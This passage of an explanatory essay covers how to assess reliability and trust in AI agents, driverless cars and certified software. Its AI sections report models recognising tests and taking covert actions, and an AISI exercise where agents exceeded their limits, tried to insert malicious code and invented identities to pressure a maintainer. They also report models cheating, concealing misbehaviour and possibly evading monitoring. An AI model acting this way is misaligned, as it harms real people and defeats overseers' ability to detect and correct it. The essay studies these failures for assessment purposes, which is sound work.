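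A figure also has to refer to a particular version of the estimate, because a model's published horizon can change even when the model has not. When METR (2026) introduced new tasks and testing software in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. The estimates for the 14 changed somewhat, though most stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its figures.

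A model can behave differently from one run to the next even when its version is fixed. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in their models' answers wherever the supplier allowed it, and still got different results from identical runs. Small rounding differences, which can depend on how busy the supplier's computers are, may be enough to make an agent take different steps.

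### Eight successes in a row

If an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of its runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds eight times in a row is

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

A customer told that an agent has a 90 per cent success rate may not expect eight independent runs to include a failure more often than not. But an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average. If she picks one task at random and runs it eight times, her chance of eight successes is 0.9.

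*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports both the average success rate over all runs and the share of tasks that an agent solves on every run. An agent that solves the same 90 per cent of tasks on every run and always fails the rest would score 90 per cent on both.

Real models are somewhere in between. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks. Its average success rate is then 0.5, but repeated runs of one randomly chosen task come out very differently from tosses of a coin:

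| Outcome | If runs were independent | With GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eight runs all succeed | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| Two runs both fail | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Eight runs all fail | 0.004 | 0.33 |

The last row matters to anyone who uses copies of a model to check one another. Copies have the same training and the same gaps in knowledge, so when one fails a task, the others often fail it too. This is called common-cause failure. Even with eight copies, all of them would fail on a third of these tasks.

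The figure of 0.43 is right for both kinds of agent on a job of eight different tasks, each chosen at random, because each task has its own one in ten chance of failure. It would be wrong if all eight tasks used the same unfamiliar database, since whatever made the agent fail on one task might make it fail on the others.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on all five runs, and reliability overall had improved only slightly across 24 months of new models. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. They accept that a model that never failed would also be consistent, but current models are far from that.

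### Models that recognise tests

There is growing evidence that AI models, like people, can behave differently when they know they are being watched. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Training the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, reduced their rate in tests from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

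In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

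These scores measure what models can do when asked. A model that isn't asked may never consider the question, or may consider it without changing its behavior. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Li and colleagues add that a model could answer dishonestly, and nobody has yet found a way to check for that.

A short calculation shows why recognition matters. Let r be the share of test cases that the system treats as tests, and s the share of real cases that it treats as tests. Let f₁ be its failure probability when it treats a case as a test, and f₂ when it treats a case as real. Then

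failure rate in tests = r × f₁ + (1 − r) × f₂

failure rate in use = s × f₁ + (1 − s) × f₂

Suppose a system treats 90 per cent of test cases and 10 per cent of real cases as tests. It never fails when it thinks it is in a test, and otherwise fails once in 100 times. It therefore fails on 0.1 per cent of test cases but 0.9 per cent of real ones. More testing would measure the 0.1 per cent more precisely but would not move the estimate closer to 0.9 per cent. If the system recognised every test, the results would contain no information about how often it fails when it does not think it is in a test.

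If f₁ and f₂ are equal, however, recognising tests does no harm. Researchers therefore need to know whether recognition changes behaviour, and the answer seems to depend on the kind of recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 openly available models, partly to learn whether they recognise tests or just react to the format of test questions. The signs of recognition remained when the researchers rewrote the questions, so format alone did not explain them. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes the ways models describe a test in their reasoning and finds that different descriptions affect behaviour differently. A single rate of "test awareness" would hide those differences, much as Cluster's 1 per cent hid the kidney patients.

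### Ten runs in 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

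The overall rate was about 8 per cent (ten of 122 runs), but no individual model had that rate. The rate was 21 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs), 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35) and zero for the other five models (44 runs in total).

Even the 21 per cent applies only to the conditions of the exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that companies normally use to block hacking. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. The behaviour still matters, but a company that sells Mythos 5 for writing letters, with the filters on, cannot use 21 per cent as an estimate of its product's failure probability.

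The runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The usual confidence interval for nine events in 43 trials assumes no trial affects another, so it would probably be too narrow here.

AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. If the agents thought the people they deceived were part of the exercise, the runs are weaker evidence of how they would treat people they knew to be real. The agents would still be dangerous, because a system can harm real people while mistaking them for part of a test.

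### Whether a system's aims matter

Researchers who test AI models increasingly ask something like what a model is trying to achieve, a question lift engineers do not ask about a brake. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes plans to study *propensities*, meaning what a system is likely to do in practice rather than what it can do.

Q had to decide whether to admit Ron to her protest group. A loyal member and a police informer would both behave well at meetings, so she could not tell from good behaviour there which he was. METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was partly reassured that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

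METR's view is coherent, even though fewer failures are always better news in ordinary testing. In an invented example, a tester gives a new model a 50 per cent chance of being harmless, a 40 per cent chance of misbehaving openly and a 10 per cent chance of misbehaving only when nobody can see. The model then passes every test. This rules out open misbehaviour, so the chance that it is harmless rises to 83 per cent, but the chance of hidden misbehaviour also rises, to 17 per cent. If hidden misbehaviour would do more than six times as much harm as open misbehaviour, the expected harm has gone up.

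A sceptic can answer that aims are not needed to explain any of this. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised a laboratory test and reduced emissions during it, and engineers only had to find out which inputs changed the cars' behaviour. On this view, test recognition is one more case of test inputs that differ from real ones, like the maintenance mode that made a program stop doing its job. Talk of aims may also overinterpret a few incidents. METR itself thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and AISI's faulty instructions probably contributed to what its agents did.

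But the agents' aim in AISI's exercise helps explain what they did. AISI concludes that they were trying to complete their assigned task and that deception was a by-product. Some went beyond their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. An assessor who thinks that an agent will pursue a task by any available route can predict trouble wherever a task is hard and controls are weak, including in untested settings that she could not identify from a list of past failures. She can check the prediction by making tasks harder or closing some of the routes.

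Questions of motive therefore still matter, but as questions about what a system would do in other circumstances. An assessor can answer them without deciding whether a machine has the kind of motives that trust between people requires. Rabanser and colleagues leave such questions out of their measures, and warn that an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals its user does not share.

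Evidence about aims also makes an estimate depend more on the developer. METR says that, without deep access to a company's internal systems, nobody can confirm that models aren't simply getting better at evading monitoring. OpenAI gave METR information about incidents inside the company, but OpenAI's legal team had to approve what METR published. METR says that this legal review did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

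### What engineers can do

An organisation can freeze the version it has tested, including the instructions and tools around the model, and test again before changing any of them. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety engineers at a 2024 workshop called for rigorous automated testing of software updates sent to machines already in service. A frozen model still needs regular retesting, because the websites and databases it uses will change. Freezing also preserves the model's faults, so the organisation has to weigh the faults it knows about against those a new version might introduce.

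Narrowing what a system may do makes test cases more like real use. The workshop's participants observed that warehouse robots had spread quickly because their tasks were clearly defined, while driverless vehicles and ships faced much more varied conditions. The restrictions can also disrupt work, because warehouse robots often stop whenever a person comes near. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time, and plans finer controls over what agents can reach.

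Monitoring can limit the harm from failures that testing did not predict. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour, but the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI is now building real-time monitoring of its exercises that can block actions.

Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, go further and argue that a fixed reliability figure is of limited use for a system that detects problems and responds to them. For crewless ships, they propose also measuring how often the system prevents a disturbance from causing a loss, how much it loses when prevention fails, and how quickly it recovers. These measures suit an AI agent whose tools sometimes break. But AISI's agents were dangerous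 because they could find ways around obstacles, so an assessor should also check which obstacles an agent treats as faults to work around and which it treats as limits to respect.

Failures that controls prevent still count as evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording prohibited actions that an agent attempted and the controls blocked. It also recommends setting minimum results before testing starts, so that nobody can choose the standard after seeing the results, and reporting each measure separately, so that a good average cannot make up for a dangerous weakness.

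With a frozen version and a stable pattern of use, an organisation can update its estimate from experience. If monitoring catches a share d of failures and has caught none in n uses, the 3/n bound becomes

p ≤ 3/(d × n)

If no failures are detected in 30,000 uses and monitoring catches every failure, the failure probability is at most one in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence. If monitoring catches only one failure in five, the bound weakens to one in 2,000. The organisation can estimate the fraction caught by planting known failures and counting how many its monitors catch. But if a system conceals its own failures, they may be harder to catch than planted ones, in which case the true bound is weaker than the calculated one.

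## Driverless cars: crash rates, public trust and the decision to permit them

The 3/n bound has shaped the argument over driverless cars for a decade. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove their safety by driving alone. Their benchmark for human drivers was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no worse, a fleet has to cover

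3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death, the total that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At its recent pace of over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million within days. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody has died, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Lorenzo Strigini pointed out, in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the calculation also assumes that neither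 the car nor its use changes. But Waymo has released new software and expanded into new cities, and it drove more than three-quarters of its 271.3 million miles after January 2025.

### What the crash studies compare

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is much better. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployment than the human benchmarks, and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has not yet been peer-reviewed, is an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Waymo also publishes running totals, using methods from its peer-reviewed papers.

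| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | 96% (87 to 99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% (60 to 75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% (68 to 89%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Injury crashes | 82% |
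| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |

Waymo's figure of a 95 per cent reduction is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anything from about 85 to 99 per cent, even if chance is the only source of error.

Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare fairly because the two groups report crashes differently. During the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each company report and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 of the 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless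 cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Including all 372 would have raised Waymo's rate to 7.4. The result therefore depends on the researchers' judgement, but they would have to have wrongly excluded 139 of the other 308 crashes, or 45 per cent, for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

Researchers also have to choose the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo adjusts for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report, which multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. In Phoenix, this adjustment accounts for the whole difference between the two benchmarks (1.33 and 1.95). In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still about 3.6 times as high even after the same adjustment to Teoh and colleagues' figure, probably because Waymo gives more weight to the crowded districts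 where its cars mostly drive, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. The cars' injury rate is lower than the human rate on both comparisons, by 76 per cent on one and 90 per cent on the other.

For all crashes worth reporting, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was only 35 per cent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, and 3 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes. None of the comparisons covers motorways, and Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow, so the comparisons don't support a failure rate for a snowy motorway.

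Streetsblog NYC (2026), a transport news site, objected that human drivers are far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues also say that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a car "safe", because the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. That comparison removes the advantage Waymo's cars would have over older cars, but it still includes drunk drivers in the human group.

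Another criticism is that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82 per cent. This is a good reply because it shows a similar reduction on a measure that empty seats cannot affect.

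### Deaths and new software

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. In the same cities, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo's cars drove, with a one in three chance of having none. The lack of fatal crashes up to 2024 is therefore very weak evidence about how the fatal crash rate of driverless cars compares with that of human drivers.

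The longer record to June 2026 is more informative but still inconclusive. At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not publish deaths separately, but it reports three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, not counting any crashes for which it could not obtain a police report. If all three were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of doing as well. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to reach a statistically significant finding on deaths.

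A death may also be hard to attribute. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), Dallas police said a car hit a man in August and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame, but an engineer looking for defects needs to know whether the Waymo could have done anything to prevent the death.

New software raises a different problem, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It says that separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it assesses every release before using it. Suppose a faulty update made the cars no better than human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would average 0.84 crashes a week with serious injury or death, so there would be a 43 per cent chance of none in the first week. Crashes in which an airbag deploys would rise from about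 one a week to six, which the company should notice quickly. Less serious crashes can therefore give an early warning of a bad release, although they are a weaker guide to how many people it would kill.

### Cruise and the value of a full account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

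The dragging was a serious design failure, since a car that has just hit someone should not move until it has located them. But one such crash is weak evidence of a crash rate, and there was little other data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used about 750,000 driverless miles from Cruise. Even if none of those miles had involved a serious-injury crash, the data would only put the rate of such crashes below 4 per million miles, and Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 0.39.

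The false report undermined estimates of Cruise's safety more than the crash did, because anyone calculating the company's crash rate would have relied on its own reports. In Devitt's terms, the dragging cast doubt on Cruise's competence. The false report also cast doubt on its integrity, and therefore on everything else it had reported.

Studies of Waymo also depend on the company's own data. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, so Teoh and colleagues used the mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if its true mileage were less than a third of the published figure. The researchers could not calculate crash rates for other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that files reports, because it compares the mix of crash types and does not need mileage. However, this method cannot show how often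 each company's cars crash. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### School buses and failures that cause no crash

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. In the autumn of 2025, cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars failing to stop. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the violations continued and that the school district had recorded 23 by late January.

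One of the later cases shows why a software update might not be enough. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the Waymo did no worse than several nearby drivers.

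In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and fewer people may have been recording violations.

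Waymo cars' failures to stop for school buses did not affect the crash statistics, because no Waymo had hit anyone while passing a bus. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, but the company cannot establish this from crash rates. It would need to compare how often its cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus. Human drivers who pass a bus each make a separate mistake, whereas Waymo cars that do so may share one fault with each other and the rest of the fleet. Lung and Carlson report another failure with a common cause. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars froze and blocked traffic.

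NHTSA is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, in which a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is sound, the car reacted very well. But the comparison starts when the child appears, so it leaves out the possibility that a careful parent might already have been driving at 10 mph. NHTSA's investigation includes how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time.

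### Surveys and the asymmetry of trust

Public trust in driverless cars is low. In an early 2025 survey by AAA, an American motoring organisation, 13 per cent of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. About six in ten said they would be afraid to ride in one.

The psychologist Paul Slovic suggested that trust of this kind recovers slowly because bad news affects it more than good news does. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), he asked students to rate how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The bad news had much more effect, and the only good news that raised trust substantially was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had the legal power to shut the plant down.

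AAA's surveys partly fit this pattern. In 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the share of drivers who were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle rose from 63 to 73 per cent within months. But the Cruise crash had no visible effect on the share, which was 68 per cent in early 2023, before the crash, and 66 per cent in early 2024. This may be because Cruise was less well known outside San Francisco.

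It can be rational to lose trust faster than one gains it. Suppose an honest company conceals a serious incident 1 per cent of the time and a dishonest one conceals it half the time, and a regulator starts out 90 per cent sure that a company is honest. If the company reports an incident fully, by Bayes' theorem her confidence should rise only to about 95 per cent, because dishonest companies often report incidents fully too. If she discovers that it concealed one, her confidence should fall to about 15 per cent, and it would then take six full reports in a row to restore it to 90 per cent. It would be irrational to lose trust as sharply after a crash that provided little evidence about either the car or the company.

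### Distrust as ignorance, acceptance as proof

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, welcomed the IIHS study. He told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by consistent data over millions of miles, not by "overreactions caused by a single viral video" or by perceptions that data don't support. Some distrust does rest on such perceptions. For example, someone who believes that Waymo's cars injure more pedestrians than human drivers do is probably mistaken, since the company reports seven such crashes where it would expect 93 from human drivers.

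But distrust comes from ignorance of the statistics only if learning them would remove the reason for it. Austin's school district had video of violations that crash rates do not include, and the violations had continued after Waymo's repair. In response to this specific danger, the district asked Waymo only to stop driving in the mornings and afternoons of school days. Similarly, a better crash rate would not have reassured someone who distrusted Cruise for filing a false report. AAA's question is about self-driving vehicles in general, so it cannot distinguish such people from those who have merely seen an alarming video.

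Public acceptance of driverless cars is not evidence that they are safe. If robotaxis were as dangerous as human drivers, a commuter who rode 2,500 miles a year in them would have about a one in 1,900 chance of being in a crash with serious injury or death that year, based on Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 such crashes per million miles. She would almost certainly avoid one whether the cars were that dangerous or twenty times safer. A million contented passengers would therefore show that the rides are comfortable and convenient, but judging their safety would still require counting crashes. Cruise had paying passengers until the month it lost its permits. Passengers also cannot accept the risk on behalf of pedestrians, who have not chosen to ride.

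### Better than average, and the cost of waiting

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that driverless cars must be safer than human drivers on average, but that this is not enough. The average could improve even if the cars shifted risk from their passengers to pedestrians. A good overall record also does not excuse careless driving for which a person would be penalized, or a known defect that keeps recurring.

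Waymo's crash figures largely resolve the concern about pedestrians, but the evidence on cyclists is less settled. Waymo reports 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists, while Teoh and colleagues found three crashes of any severity, a count consistent with anything from a 62 per cent reduction to nearly four times the human rate. The school bus incidents support Koopman's other points. No court would excuse a driver for passing a stopped school bus on the grounds that she had avoided 20 collisions elsewhere, and parents have reason to want the fault repaired even if the cars prevent more injuries than they cause.

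Those who favour faster deployment answer that every restriction also harms people. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, stopping the whole fleet for two months would lead to seven or eight more such crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND modelling study, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

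This reasoning assumes that people would otherwise have driven or taken a human-driven taxi. At Waymo's injury rate, injuries would rise only if people travelled more than five miles by robotaxi for each mile of human driving replaced. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train trip, however, adds some risk.

The harm from delay also depends on how much driving a restriction prevents. Austin accounts for about 8 per cent of Waymo's miles so far. If that share still holds, and a fifth of the driving there falls in the hours when school buses run, the school district's requested pause would remove some 60,000 miles a week. Human drivers covering the same distance would cause a crash with serious injury or death about once in two years, based on Waymo's benchmark for Austin. The harm from delay is a strong argument against a general ban, but it gives Waymo little reason to refuse the school district's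 request while the fault remains.

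## What standards, laws and safety cases mean by trustworthy

Officials who permit driverless cars or dosing programs need a written standard they can check them against. Many of the documents they use call this standard "trustworthiness", but define it differently. Some list properties of the system, some list steps its makers must take, and some refer to what people expect of it.

### Official definitions

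Engineers often start from a 2004 paper on dependable computing by Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, which defines dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". A committee of the US National Research Council adopted this definition in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007).

Avizienis and colleagues divide dependability into availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability, as listed in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023). Engineers can put a number on at least the first two. The word "justifiably" adds a requirement for evidence. Jackson argues in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that even a system that never fails is not dependable without evidence, just as a download from an unknown website is not safe merely because it happens to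 contain no virus.

Dependability in this sense is closer to warranted trust than to trustworthiness. If a fire destroyed a lift's test records, its failure rate would stay the same, but the lift would become less dependable. That sounds odd, but the definition suits certifiers, who can act only on the evidence they have.

The 2004 paper also defines a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. An engineer can measure this once somebody has decided what is acceptable. The paper's definition of trust hardly involves an attitude. A talk abstract from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, gives that definition as one system's dependence on another, plus acceptance that the other is dependable. A pump that delivers whatever dose a program sends it "trusts" the program in this sense, because the pump's designers accepted the dependence.

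NIST, the American standards institute, names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its voluntary 2023 risk management framework. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful biases managed. Most of these are properties of the system, and testers can measure some of them, for example by comparing error rates across groups of people. Accountability is an exception because it depends on what an organisation does after a failure. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much of each characteristic is enough and which should take priority when they conflict, as when a full explanation would reveal private data.

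The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Trustworthiness in this sense is a property of the system, but it depends on people's attitudes. Scatter, the dosing program that gets one dose in a hundred wrong, would be trustworthy in a hospital that expects no more than two errors in a hundred and untrustworthy in one that expects no more than one in a thousand. A company could make its product more trustworthy by persuading customers to expect less. A defender of the definition can reply that it has to serve banks as well as hospitals, and that regulators are also stakeholders and are harder to persuade than customers.

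EASA, the European aviation regulator, mainly describes a process. According to Chance and colleagues' summary of its concept paper on machine learning, applicants analyse a system's safety, security and ethics, following the European Commission's ethical guidelines. An applicant could complete every analysis and find that the system is unsafe, so completing the process does not mean that the system passes.

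Chance and colleagues define a trustworthiness quality as one that the people concerned believe "promotes reliance or enables adoption". A polite voice would meet that definition. They largely avoid this problem by also requiring an objective assessment against standards, but they find that standards are still lacking for some qualities, such as fairness.

### Acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, including software that sorts job applications. One of its stated purposes is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI. Makers of a high-risk system must identify its risks and reduce them until they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

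Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object that the EU has confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Their argument, which rests on a review of research into trust and public-sector AI, runs roughly as follows:

1. The EU presents the Act as a way to win citizens' trust in AI.
2. Under the Act, a system is trustworthy if its risks are acceptable.
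3. People's trust in a system also depends on their trust in the institutions that oversee it and in the people who design and use it.
4. A system can therefore meet the Act's requirements and still be widely distrusted, while people may trust one that does not deserve it.
5. The EU's idea of trust is therefore too simple, and it is promising more than the Act can deliver.

Laux and colleagues also object that the draft law leaves AI developers to assess risk, and so to decide whether their own products are trustworthy, according to the summary of their view in The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023). Laux and colleagues would give the people affected a larger role. The makers of Nickel's recruitment software, for example, could decide that a small remaining bias was acceptable without asking any of the applicants it would harm.

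The best defence of the Act is that a law can make companies reduce risks but cannot make citizens trust those companies, and should not try to. If trust rose while the systems stayed the same, overreliance would increase. *Beyond trustworthy AI* notes that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust, which a defender could count as a merit. The Act also does more than test whether risks are acceptable. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, however accurate the system is. It also requires records and human oversight, and lets authorities investigate and fine companies.

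This defence answers the complaint that the Act won't produce trust. It does less to answer the complaint about who decides, because the makers of most high-risk systems may assess their own products before selling them, and an authority may not examine those products until something has gone wrong. The EU could also have avoided some of the criticism by writing "acceptable risk" wherever it meant that.

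Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The first bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties on makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amendments also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

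### Certifying how software is made

Civil aviation had to decide what to accept as evidence decades before the AI Act. Testing cannot confirm that software meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so certifiers judge software by how its makers developed it. They long used the standard DO-178B and now use its replacement, DO-178C. The standard assigns each program a level based on how bad its failure would be. Higher levels require more work, such as tracing each line of code to a written requirement and having someone other than the author review it.

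At the highest level, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose a lift may move only if its doors are shut and either a passenger or a technician has given a command. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough. Such tests are good at exposing faulty logic, but they do not produce a failure rate and cannot show that the rule itself is right. Jackson adds that such testing is extremely costly and that studies had yet to confirm its benefits.

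Littlewood and Strigini summed up the DO-178B position as demanding a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove it, and then adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some people called this a caricature. Others agreed that the target could not be demonstrated and concluded that DO-178B was right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that following good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable program, and that there was little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508, a similar standard for industrial equipment, still could not agree on what following it showed about a system's failure probability.

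They thought it would be more honest for a regulator to refuse a system, permit it while admitting to limited confidence, or set a less demanding target and openly defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk. Regulators had instead been moving toward stricter targets. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, which was a hundred times stricter than the target for the system at Sizewell B.

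The National Research Council similarly concluded that a better process can lead to better software, but that the connection is too weak to count as evidence that a particular program is dependable. Even an organisation with the best process can produce a seriously flawed program. Jackson cites a radiotherapy machine in Panama whose poorly engineered software led to fatal overdoses in 2001, although the US Food and Drug Administration had certified it.

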